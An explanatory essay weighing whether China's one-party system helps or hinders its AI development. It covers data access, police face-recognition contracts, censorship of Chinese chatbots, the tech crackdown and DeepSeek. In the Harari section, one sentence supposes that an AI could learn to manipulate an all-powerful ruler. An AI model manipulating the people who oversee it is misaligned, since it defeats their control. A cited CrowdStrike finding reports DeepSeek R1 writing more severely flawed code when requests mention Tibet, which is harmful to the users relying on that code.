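# Does China's authoritarian political system help or hinder its AI development?

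## Why did many observers expect China's system to give it an edge in AI, and why did others doubt it?

China and the United States build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled China since 1949, without competitive national elections or courts that can overrule it. The Party and the government it directs work as one system, called the party-state. Since about 2017, writers have disagreed over whether that system gives China an advantage in AI or holds it back. Those who see an advantage point to data, state money, weak privacy protection and the power to build quickly, while those who see a handicap cite censorship, crackdowns on companies, wasted investment and the loss of researchers.

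The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can observe how AI in China would have developed over the last ten years under a different political system. A feature of Chinese AI counts as an effect of authoritarian rule only if it would disappear, or shrink a good deal, under a government answerable to voters and courts. Censorship meets that test, as do access to personal data that no judge can refuse, exit controls (rules that make certain people get official approval before they leave the country), and the state's power to break up or seize a company whose owners have no real legal recourse. A population of 1.4 billion does not, since India has more people and holds elections. Neither do large numbers of engineering graduates, or subsidies, which the United States and Japan also pay to chipmakers. Some cases are mixed. A democratic China might well subsidise AI, for example, but more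 slowly and with more public debate about the cost.

Export controls further complicate the comparison. These are US-led limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which Washington tightened sharply in October 2022. If a Chinese laboratory falls behind, the cause may be a shortage of chips rather than Party rule. If it keeps up, the controls may have helped. Fortune (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, arguing in 2025 that they gave Chinese firms "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to move faster. Restricted chips also still reach China. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary published in December 2026, put the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. The controls are also partly a result of China's political system, because Washington restricts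 China, but not Japan or South Korea, partly out of fear of what the party-state would do with the chips. Whether to count the harm they cause as an effect of authoritarian rule depends on the question being asked.

### Kai-Fu Lee and the age of implementation

The best-known case for a Chinese advantage came from Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born computer scientist who ran Google's China business until 2009 and then founded Sinovation Ventures, a Beijing venture capital firm. In *AI Superpowers*, Lee (2018) traced China's enthusiasm for AI to AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that beat the leading players of the board game Go. Less than two months after AlphaGo defeated the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, the central government published a plan to make China the world's centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2017, Chinese investors provided 48% of AI venture funding worldwide, ahead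 of the United States for the first time.

In a talk that the Council on Foreign Relations published as *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, Lee called deep learning, in which a many-layered network learns patterns from large amounts of data, the only real breakthrough in 62 years of AI research. Lee did not expect another soon. If the main algorithms are common knowledge, AI has moved from an age of discovery, in which a few brilliant researchers hold the advantage, to an age of implementation, in which companies apply known methods to one business after another. In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, Lee said that what matters then is "speed, execution, capital, and access to a large amount of data".

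The book names four ingredients as abundant data, tenacious entrepreneurs, well-trained AI scientists and a supportive policy environment. Lee gave data the most weight. The Thinking Ahead Institute's *Book review AI superpowers* (2020) summarises the reason: a few middling engineers with much more data will usually beat a world-class expert with less. Lee estimated that a Chinese app has three to four times as many users as its American equivalent and collects three to four times as much data on each of them, because people in China pay, travel, shop and order food through their phones. Multiplying the two gives a lead of nine to sixteen times, and Lee spoke of a tenfold difference.

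Lee granted the United States a ten-to-one lead among perhaps a thousand "super experts", but thought China had more of the next hundred thousand competent engineers and many more of the million people with basic training. Lee also considered China's entrepreneurs "gladiatorial", hardened by a market in which rivals copied one another ruthlessly. Lee played down the role of government money, since the 2017 plan had, as far as Lee knew, no central funding attached. In Lee's view, the plan instead made banks that read it more willing to buy AI software and led cities to compete to build research parks and roads for driverless cars.

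Lee's argument rests mostly on features of China other than one-party rule. China's data come mainly from a large population that went straight from cash to phone payments, although weak limits on data collection and a home market largely closed to Google and Facebook also help. Its supply of engineers comes from the size of its population and its schooling, and its entrepreneurs owe little to the Party. Of the four advantages, policy depends most on the political system, but only in part. Other governments also publish AI strategies, though few can change how banks and mayors behave by publishing one.

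Preston McAfee, a former chief economist at Microsoft, thought China's political system was a hindrance. In *Review of AI Superpowers*, he conceded that economists probably underrate command systems when speed is critical, citing Beijing's subway and the bullet trains, but he also pointed to idle steel mills and empty planned cities. He saw the fraud and dirty tricks that Lee half admired as symptoms of missing due process. He argued that weak courts deter investment over time, and that one-party rule worsens habits of deference that already discourage independent research. He also saw a tension in the argument that China's data gives it an advantage. If the Chinese market is so peculiar that only local firms can succeed in it, data from it will be of little use anywhere else.

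Lee had already identified the weak point, telling the Council on Foreign Relations audience that another breakthrough would probably leave the United States in front. That breakthrough was already under way. In 2017 Google researchers had published the transformer, a network design that made possible the large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. OpenAI's ChatGPT brought such models to the public in November 2022. In the talk *How the Rise of AI in China Can Benefit the World*, Lee (2025) recalled urging China's technology giants to buy the chips for this work, but they were unwilling because they saw no profit in it. By Lee's account, the first Chinese buyer of a thousand such chips was a government-backed institute in Beijing. This is one participant's memory, but it complicates both sides of the debate, because China lost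 its early position through commercial caution and a state body took the risk that companies refused.

In the same talk, Lee narrowed the claim about data. He said the United States had as much usable material as China for training language models, perhaps more, and that China's advantage was in records of what people do inside apps.

Lee's estimates of the gap have also varied. In March 2025, two months after the Chinese startup DeepSeek surprised the industry with a cheap and capable model, Lee told Reuters, in an interview carried by The Standard, that China had been six to nine months behind in everything but was now about three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in a few areas. In November 2026, Lee put Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) six to twelve months behind the leading American companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026,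 *'Chinese companies are born to make money'*). The two estimates measure different things, so they don't prove that the gap grew, but they also don't support the idea that it has been steadily closing.

Lee's view of export controls hardened over the same period. He called them a "double edged sword" in March 2025 and a "nuisance" that December, and by the summer of 2026 he was saying they had "failed", according to the profile published with the 2025 talk. In November 2026 he said they were not even the main reason Chinese firms build frugal models, since those firms want profits more than they want to reach general AI first. He also denied that the government had organised the release of open-weight models, and credited market competition. However, Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that investors with government ties took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025. Lee also has a stake in the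 matter. The Wire China found Chinese government bodies among Sinovation's backers, including a finance bureau in Xiamen that invested roughly $68 million. It also reported that Lee's own AI company, 01.AI, had to make do with Chinese chips, which Lee called "not fun".

### The case from political control

In *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt adopted Lee's reasoning about data and implementation and gave the party-state a much larger role. They described China's government, laws, attitudes to privacy and ties between companies and officials as "green lights" where America had yellow and red ones. Their clearest example was face recognition. The Party had given the country's four leading firms access to a database of more than 1.4 billion citizens' photographs, and one venture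 capitalist estimated that Chinese firms had a million times more images than American ones. The central government also set targets that made cities compete to install cameras and road sensors.

They added a motive that Lee had left out. They argued that the party needs AI to survive because it means to govern 1.4 billion people without elections, so it will keep funding AI when a commercial investor would stop. They forecast that the United States would keep a narrow lead for five years and that China would then "catch up and pass us quickly thereafter".

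Those five years ended in 2025, and in late 2026 Lee, who is as favourable to Chinese AI as any prominent commentator, still judged Chinese models to be behind. But Allison and Schmidt were writing chiefly about applying AI, and like Lee they said that the advantage would pass to the United States if progress came from breakthroughs. Their evidence was also strongest for uses where the state is the main customer, such as face recognition. The photographs of citizens used to train those systems do very little for a system that writes software.

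China's leaders base their own case on the "whole-nation system", which concentrates state, company and university resources on a chosen national goal, and they hardly mention data. The phrase recalls the state programmes that built China's atomic bomb and first satellite. The State Council's AI plan of July 2017 lists among its principles the socialist system's capacity to concentrate forces on major undertakings, but also that the market should lead and companies should choose their technical routes. In September 2022 a Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping approved guidelines for a "new-type" whole-nation system to master core technologies. These call for stronger Party and state leadership of major research and also for full use of market mechanisms. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi invoked the system again, admitted that China had gaps to close, and called for an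 "independent, controllable" base of AI hardware and software.

The doctrine's claim of an advantage rests on past projects. But when Chinese engineers set out to build a bomb and a satellite, other countries had already shown that both would work. *China Won't Win the Race for AI Dominance* (2020), by the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey and a co-author, argues more generally that a state can plan imitation, because it knows the target, but not discovery. The Soviet Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all grew fast with heavy state direction while they were catching up, and none of them overtook the United States. This is a good argument against expecting China to invent the next method first, but it applies much less to a country content to stay a few months behind and copy well, which is roughly how Lee now describes Chinese firms.

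Control can also conflict with the doctrine's other aims. Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 that China would promote its open-source models abroad and train AI practitioners across the developing world. Tan (2026) reported in *China wants the world to use its AI* that regulators were at the same time discussing whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced models.

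### Does AI help tyranny, or does tyranny help AI?

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, a 2018 essay for The Atlantic, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI might turn a dictatorship's desire to concentrate information into an advantage. He started from an old explanation of why democracies won the twentieth century. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships gathered both in one place, where no ministry could process the information fast enough. By this explanation, Soviet planning failed for that reason. Harari argued that AI removes the handicap because it can process far more information than a ministry and learns better the more data it has in one place.

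Most of Harari's argument concerns whether AI helps tyranny, not whether tyranny helps AI. A government that is bad at developing AI could still use it to rule more effectively by buying the technology abroad, as many do. On the second question, Harari suggested that a regime that ordered every citizen to hand over DNA and medical records would pull ahead in genetics and medical research. Whether tyranny helps AI in this way depends on how valuable compulsory data is, which is an empirical question.

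Most replies have addressed the claim about ruling. The political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued in Foreign Affairs that autocrats lack honest information rather than processing power. People who fear punishment hide what they think, and officials who fear demotion falsify their reports. A machine-learning system trained on such records reproduces their errors, and because its output matches the reports, the ruler grows more confident in both.

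*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) raises a statistical objection. Any system that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and someone must decide how high a score triggers action. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also many harmless people, whose treatment breeds resentment, while a high threshold spares the harmless but misses opponents. Better engineering reduces the errors, but someone still has to choose a threshold, and the choice is harder because real threats are rare. Suppose that 10,000 people in a population of one billion are planning serious resistance, and that a system catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It will flag 9,900 plotters and about ten million innocent people, or about a thousand for every plotter it catches.

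Anastasopoulos and Lian expect regimes to swing abruptly between the two errors. Their example is the end of China's "zero covid" policy in December 2022, when Beijing abandoned strict lockdowns after nationwide protests. The case illustrates a sudden reversal, but it is weaker evidence about AI because the lockdowns resulted from political orders and local officials' incentives, not from an algorithm.

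Harari has since qualified his claim. In *Nexus* (2024), he pointed out that a dictatorship cannot deter a chatbot by threatening it with prison, and that a chatbot trained on a constitution that promises free speech may take the promise literally. He also thought autocracies were more vulnerable than democracies to losing control of AI, because a system that learns to manipulate a suspicious ruler who holds all the power doesn't need to manipulate anyone else. The first worry is relevant to AI development because a government that fears what a model might say has a reason to delay its release.

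### Institutions and invention

A broader reason for doubt predates the AI debate. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who later shared a Nobel prize in economics, divided institutions into inclusive ones and extractive ones, which let a narrow elite take wealth and block challengers. Extractive institutions can still produce growth for decades by moving workers from farms to factories and adopting foreign technology. But Acemoglu and Robinson argued that they cannot sustain invention, because inventors and investors hold back when those in power may seize the proceeds, and because the elite resists new industries that would create rival centres of wealth. They expected China's growth to fade unless its politics opened up.

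The political scientist Jennifer Lind replied in *Autocracy 2.0* (2025) that autocrats can understand the same economic arguments and practice what she calls "smart authoritarianism". Some, with Singapore as their model, have learned to give companies and researchers enough freedom to innovate while keeping the controls they need to stay in power, and they prefer quiet pressure to open terror. On this view, China's rise in technology is what one would expect from a competent autocracy.

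The two sides differ on whether a ruler can keep a promise of restraint that no court will enforce. Acemoglu and Robinson think investors will eventually stop believing it. Lind thinks the promise only has to be credible enough to attract investment. China's technology companies attracted enormous investment on such a promise for two decades, until the 2020 to 2022 campaign against large internet firms tested it. Both theories are hard to refute. Acemoglu and Robinson set no date for the stall they predict and can describe any success so far as catching up, while a defender of smart authoritarianism can call any policy smart once it has worked.

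Frey tried to support the institutional case with data and found that none of the 100 most-cited patents since 2003 came from China. The same essay opens with American experts in 1988 alarmed at Japan's progress in computers. Frey argued that Japan failed to overtake the United States even without censorship, so China faces a harder task. But Japan stalled despite being a democracy with secure property rights, so a Chinese stall would not by itself show that Party rule was the cause.

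### Swings in Western opinion

Western judgements of China's AI prospects have reversed at least twice since 2017, while its political system has stayed much the same or grown stricter. Observers seem to have judged the system's merits by the latest product launch.

Schmidt continued to warn that China would catch up with America in AI, even as the expected date moved back. *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, an early sceptical essay by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, quotes his 2017 prediction that China would catch up by 2020 and be better by 2025. *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), from CNAS, a Washington think tank, treated that warning as a wake-up call. By 2021 Schmidt chaired a national commission that told Congress America's lead was down to a few years, as reported in Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission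 warns* (2021).

After ChatGPT's release, opinion shifted toward doubt. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) that Chinese language models trailed American ones by two or three years and relied heavily on American research, and that censorship and chip controls would hold them back further. They concluded that fear of China was a poor reason to leave American AI unregulated. In January 2025, The Wire China still described China's AI promise as "notably underwhelming" and reported an estimate that the country's AI sector was about as large as Britain's.

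Schmidt had by then changed his view again, as The Harvard Crimson (2024) noted, telling a Harvard audience in November 2024 that the United States was falling behind. DeepSeek's model came out the same month as the Wire China profile, and alarm became widespread. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an action plan on winning the AI race. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, objected that no such contest has a single finish line or winner. American firms meanwhile kept a large lead in computing power, the resource that export controls target. Foreign Affairs put their share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 70 percent and Chinese companies' share at about ten percent.

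## Does the state's control of data and speech make Chinese AI better or worse?

More data improves a machine-learning system only if the data suit its task. A face-recognition system has to recognize the same person from different angles and in different light, so it needs many pictures of each face, preferably with names attached. Police cameras and China's identity-card database supply both. A credit-scoring system needs records of people's income, spending, borrowing and repayment. Phone payment companies hold much of this for hundreds of millions of people.

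The data advantage that Kai-Fu Lee described in 2018 was real for the AI of the time, but it matters much less for large language models. These models learn mostly by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in text, and they can pick up grammar, facts, ways of arguing and programming languages only from text that contains them. Street footage contains almost no text. A payment record shows that someone spent 32 yuan at a noodle shop, and a billion such records teach a model very little about drafting a contract or repairing a program. Later stages of training use answers that people have rated, or mathematics and coding problems that a computer can check, and the police have no special supply of either.

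In a 2024 essay for Project Syndicate, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang still made a general case that authoritarian rule gives China a data advantage. Zhang argued that surveillance creates demand for AI, and that government contracts let companies train on large stores of public and private data. China has privacy and intellectual property laws, but in Zhang's view officials enforce them loosely when strict enforcement would hinder AI development. Western companies, by contrast, face strict compliance rules and copyright lawsuits, and the European Union has banned most face recognition in public spaces.

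China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, restrains companies more than it restrains the state. Companies need consent or another legal ground to handle personal data, and they may use images from cameras in public places only for public security unless the person separately agrees. Read literally, this stops a company from training a shop's face-recognition system on police video. But the law gives state agencies broad freedom to collect data for their own duties, and a citizen has little chance of getting a court to enforce it against the police. Zhang's argument still holds for data that the police choose to share, but it is weaker for data that companies gather themselves.

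Copyright is the part of Zhang's argument that applies to language models, and the advantage there looks small because American companies trained on much of the same material and dealt with the lawsuits afterwards. Good Chinese text is also scarcer than China's population would suggest. Chinese makes up a small share of the open web, and much of what people in China write is inside apps such as WeChat, where outside programs can't collect it. Censors have removed some of the rest. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), note that material on protests and other collective action is largely missing from Chinese training text. Chinese laboratories make up the shortfall with text in English and other languages, which their rivals can collect too. James Wang, an investor quoted in ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of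 Chinese AI*, said that "the data everyone uses is largely the same".

### Police contracts and face recognition

The best evidence that repression can help AI comes from face recognition. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy face-recognition software, whether the software then reduces unrest, and whether the companies that sell it go on to produce more. They counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 using GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They then identified 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and face-recognition companies in the finance ministry's records of nearly three million government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019. To track what the industry produced, they used the software registrations of 7,837 face-recognition companies with the industry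 ministry, and sorted the products into government and commercial software with a neural network.

Beraja and colleagues found that unrest led police to buy more face-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture, usually a city and its surroundings, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely figures vary around their average), police purchases of the technology there rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the next quarter.

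Something else, such as a local economic boom, could cause both the protests and the purchases. To address this, the researchers used the weather, because thunder or heavy rain changes the chance that a crowd gathers on a given day but should otherwise have little to do with what software the police buy. An automatic procedure chose, from 18 weather measurements and their combinations, the ones that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether unrest was under way elsewhere in China that day. Purchases rose even more after unrest predicted in this way, by 0.35 to 0.38 of a standard deviation. The software also seemed to curb protest. Weather that favoured protest had about a quarter less effect on unrest where the police already had one standard deviation more of the software. This result is less secure, because prefectures did not acquire the software at random.

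To study the effect on companies, they called a contract "politically motivated" if a public security agency signed it in a prefecture where unrest in the previous quarter had been above the median. This is a proxy, because they did not observe why an agency bought the software. They followed each company before and after its first such contract. Two years later, the company had released about 10 more products than it otherwise would have, a 48.6% increase, and about half of the extra products were for commercial customers. Companies that won these contracts had not been growing unusually fast beforehand.

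The 48.6% increase is relative to all the products a company had released before its contract, so it doesn't mean that the company's pace of work rose by half. The exact estimate of 10.7 additional products is about 48.6% of 22, which matches the average of 22.1 products that companies had released before their contracts. Companies varied widely around that average, with a standard deviation of 33, so a few prolific ones may account for much of the gain.

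Any government contract brings money and connections, so Beraja and colleagues compared police contracts with contracts from other public bodies, such as state banks, hospitals and schools, signed in prefectures with similarly high recent unrest. Companies with police contracts released 9.8 more products. After adjusting for the size of the company and the contract, the difference fell to 4.0 and was no longer statistically significant. When they used the weather to predict which prefectures had unrest, it was 4.1 and significant. As they point out, adjusting for the value of a contract removes part of the real effect, because money is one of the ways a contract helps. But any government can spend money on software, so about four products is the safer estimate of what police work adds beyond a large contract.

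Companies with police contracts were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting, which Beraja and colleagues describe as a tripling. But they found only 176 export deals among all 7,837 companies, and they don't state the starting rate that tripled.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) tried to isolate the effect of the data in a companion study, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*. They compared police contracts in prefectures with many surveillance cameras per person to those in prefectures with few. All the companies had police customers, so any difference should mostly reflect the amount of video. Over three years, companies working in the camera-rich prefectures released 1.9 more commercial products (20.2%) and 2.9 more government products (51.9%) than the others. The commercial gap remained when they excluded Beijing and Shanghai, and when they excluded contracts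 in a company's home province, where political connections might matter most. They suggest that a company can reuse what it learns from police video, for example to follow shoppers through a store. But they counted cameras and did not observe what video the police handed over. Their contract data also end in 2019, before the privacy law restricted this kind of reuse.

Both studies cover only face recognition in the 2010s, a much narrower subject than the title of Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* suggests. Product counts are also a poor measure of quality. But the results hold when only major releases are counted, and Chinese companies took the top four places in a US government test of face-recognition accuracy, so the extra products were probably not all trivial. In the working-paper version of the companion study, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) warned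 that demand for surveillance could distort innovation and draw resources away from other work. *AI-tocracy* found no such harm to other face-recognition companies, but its data could not show whether other kinds of AI were harmed.

Beraja and colleagues say they do not think repression is the main source of China's AI innovation. They compare the effect to that of American military research, which produced the internet under a democracy. A democratic China would still have police who buy software, but it would probably have fewer cameras and tighter rules on sharing the footage, as Europe does. Some of the gain is therefore an effect of authoritarian rule.

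### What a model may say

China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services to "uphold core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a provider must pass a security assessment and register the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

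*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an analysis by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, describes the test a provider must pass. The provider submits 2,000 questions, and its model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably, either by refusing or by answering within approved limits. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. The provider must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords. The limit on refusals suggests that regulators want models to be usable as well as compliant, but CEIAS thinks companies probably write the harmless questions themselves, which would make the limit easy to meet.

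Registration has not kept companies out of the market. Some 238 services completed it in 2024, and the total had reached 611 by November 2025. The delay is harder to measure. Baidu, the search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the public until the end of August, which is a long wait in this field. Some of that time probably went on ordinary engineering, because Baidu's chief executive had admitted at the presentation that the model was "not perfect". Companies can also keep training new models while they wait, because the rules cover public services but not internal research. Neither CEIAS nor Pan and Xu estimate what companies spend to comply. Compliance can also affect training data. After an enforcement campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards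 for collecting web pages.

Training a model to avoid certain subjects is unreliable, so companies also place separate filters around it. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied these filters in March 2025 by intercepting the traffic between their browser and five Chinese chatbots. The filters acted on the user's question, around the web search, or on the answer as the model produced it. Out of 80 sensitive questions in simplified Chinese, Baidu's service blocked 76% at least once, Kimi 49%, DeepSeek 38%, Alibaba's Qwen 30% and ByteDance's Doubao 6%. All five companies work under the same national rules, so the spread suggests they have a good deal of discretion in how they comply.

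In some cases, the filter removed an answer after the server had sent most of it. Qwen, for example, correctly named Xi Jinping as China's leader before a content warning replaced the reply. This kind of filtering does not reduce the model's ability to answer.

Pan and Xu used companies' APIs to measure how often the models themselves refuse to answer. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing on events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. They asked four Chinese and five American models each question in up to 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60.2% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM, which has academic origins, 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

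Some answers the Chinese models did give were badly wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the American range.

Pan and Xu also tested explanations other than regulation. The gap between Chinese and other models shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive topics, which would not be expected if the Chinese models were simply weaker. A model's origin mattered more than the language of the question, which suggests that Chinese-language training text was not the whole cause. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect.

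These patterns suggest that regulation was the cause, but they can't prove it. Pan and Xu compared models from different companies, mostly at a single point in time, rather than the same model with and without the rules. ChatGLM's academic background could explain its openness just as well as its release date does. Refusal rates also depend on which questions are asked and what counts as a refusal. ChinaFile reports that when researchers at the University of Southern California asked DeepSeek's R1 model more than 600 sensitive questions, it gave no answer at all to fewer than 2% of them. More often, it gave an answer that avoided the question or repeated propaganda.

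### Effects beyond Chinese politics

Distorted answers about Tiananmen Square matter to people who want to know what happened there, but they matter less to AI development unless the same controls also damage work on other subjects. There is some evidence that these controls do. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because an inscription on nearby rocks praises Mao Zedong.

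In April 2026 CEIAS tested such spillover more widely, asking four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and, separately, Taiwan. On sensitive subjects such as human rights or political opposition, Kimi gave official Chinese positions instead of discussing the country in about a third of its answers, and DeepSeek did so in about a quarter. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On the ten worst topics, the average rate across the four models was 24% in English and 59% in Mandarin. The models answered questions about food, geography, education and most economic and technical subjects normally, except when the questions concerned Taiwan. The exact rates are uncertain because CEIAS asked each question only once in each language, used an AI model to score the answers, and reached the models through OpenRouter,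 an intermediary whose suppliers may add their own instructions. Even so, models that substitute official Chinese positions in this way are poorly suited to analysing foreign policy.

The most direct evidence of harm to a non-political task comes from programming. CEIAS cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. Adding a politically sensitive detail to the request, such as that the code was for use in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to 50%. This is a serious defect for anyone whose work involves those subjects, but it doesn't show that censorship makes the model worse at ordinary programming.

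Censorship appears to have held back Chinese language models much less than some observers expected. In 2023 Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, predicted that it would keep them from approaching the level of ChatGPT. DeepSeek's R1, which was subject to the same rules, came close to the leading American models in January 2025. By ChinaFile's account, Chinese laboratories later had six of the twenty highest-ranked models in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. A likely reason is that mathematics and coding contain little that a censor would want to remove, and that companies can add most of the political restrictions late in training or in a filter.

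Censorship could still do some smaller harm to Chinese models. Yaqiu Wang, a researcher on free expression at the University of Chicago, argued in ChinaFile that censorship shapes the material a model learns from, so that falsehoods spread into non-political subjects and lower the model's general quality. This is plausible for history, law and the social sciences, where the missing material is relevant to many questions. Such harm could explain some of the gap between Chinese and American models, but so could the shortage of chips. To separate the two, researchers would need to train the same model with and without the political restrictions and compare the results on ordinary tasks. Pan and Xu, CEIAS, and Ablove and colleagues all tested finished products, so their results cannot provide that comparison.

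Censorship has not put off many foreign users either. Three Chinese laboratories were consistently among the ten most used on OpenRouter in the second half of 2025. Businesses mostly want a model to answer questions about orders and subscriptions, and they can modify an open-weight model if they object to its political answers. Within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1, the American company Perplexity released a version that it said was free of political censorship. The state's power over data has caused more trouble abroad. Canada, Australia, Taiwan and several US agencies have barred DeepSeek from official devices, chiefly because the company stores users' data in China, where the authorities could demand it.

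## What has political control over companies and researchers done to China's AI firms?

The party-state has power over AI companies and their staff, as well as over what AI models may output. In the tech crackdown of 2020 to 2022, it used that power against the country's largest internet companies. In 2026 it began to restrict travel by leading AI staff at private firms.

### The tech crackdown

For two decades, regulators had mostly left these companies alone because officials wanted the growth and the companies lobbied well. By 2021, the five largest had a combined market value of $1.87 trillion, about 10.5% of China's GDP, according to City University of Hong Kong. The authorities had not yet brought a major antitrust case against any of them.

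The campaign began with Ant Group, the payments and lending affiliate of the shopping company Alibaba. In October 2020 Jack Ma, who founded both, complained in a speech in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulators were stifling innovation. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's listing, which would have raised more than $34 billion, the most in history. Ma disappeared from public view for about three months. In December the Party announced that it would prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital", and the antitrust agencies began to act with what Marco Colino, in *The Incursion of Antitrust into China's Platform Economy*, calls "methodical and unrelenting thoroughness".

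In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 domestic sales, for pressuring merchants to sell only on its sites. The ride-hailing company Didi raised $4.4 billion in New York on 30 June 2021. Within days, the internet regulator opened a cybersecurity review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange a year later and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion.

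The pressure eased in stages. In April 2022, with Covid lockdowns hurting the economy, the Politburo promised to support the internet platforms. Didi's app returned in January 2023, and that July a fine of about $1 billion for Ant closed the last of the big cases. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma to a televised meeting with private entrepreneurs. A week later, Alibaba said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years.

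*When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, estimates the campaign's effect on new companies by studying the antitrust guidelines for internet platforms that took effect on 7 February 2021. It compares 41 technology-related industries in which Alibaba, Tencent, Didi and other large platforms had been heavily involved beforehand with 127 others between 2020 and 2022. Relative to the others, monthly investments in the 41 industries fell by 22.66% and the entry of new firms fell by 17.37%. Most of the decline was in early-stage funding.

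Fewer startups appeared in the industries where China restrained its big platforms, even though restraining a dominant company is supposed to make room for new ones. Rong and colleagues attribute this to investors' uncertainty about which business models regulators would tolerate once a startup had grown. The startups that did appear were less likely to resemble the big platforms.

Comparing the two groups of industries removes some of the effect of Covid, because lockdowns hit both, though not necessarily equally. Export controls can explain very little of the result, because the United States did not impose its broad limits on advanced chips until October 2022, near the end of the study period.

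But a gap between two groups does not show that total investment fell. If investors put 100 yuan into each group and then move 10 from food delivery to chip design, the exposed group falls to 90 and the other rises to 110. The exposed group is then about 18% below the other, although total investment is unchanged. Rong and colleagues say the decline does not seem to come from investors moving their money abroad, but this leaves open how much of it moved within China.

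Defenders of the crackdown say it was meant to redirect investment. They argue that too many of China's best engineers were working on shopping, games and advertising, and that the crackdown pushed them and their investors toward chips, robots and AI. Investment did shift toward these industries during this period. However, American sanctions on the telecoms company Huawei had already made Chinese buyers want domestic chips, and the state was subsidising chipmakers directly, so the money might have moved without the crackdown.

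The crackdown came at a bad time for AI. OpenAI released GPT-3, the model that first showed what scale could do for language models, in mid-2020, and ChatGPT in November 2022. For most of the time between those releases, the Chinese companies with the most money and computing power were dealing with regulators and falling share prices. The crackdown may have added to their caution, but it was probably not the main cause of the delay. Alibaba still trained a model with ten trillion parameters in 2021, the year it was fined, and according to Kai-Fu Lee, the technology giants saw no profit in buying chips for language models.

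Democracies also fine technology companies, and Rong and colleagues note that privacy laws in Europe and California had similar unintended effects. The way officials carried out the crackdown was more distinctively authoritarian. The exchange stopped a record listing days after the founder criticised regulators. Officials had Didi removed from app stores before the review reached a finding, and neither company could expect a court to intervene.

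### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the Hangzhou hedge fund High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it from High-Flyer's profits, without venture capital. High-Flyer used machine learning to trade shares and had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the US export controls of October 2022. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made to keep selling to China. The US banned exports of the H800 to China too in October 2023.

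On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek trained it largely by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems that a computer could check. R1 roughly matched o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had first shown four months earlier. DeepSeek published R1's parameters and a description of how it was trained. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

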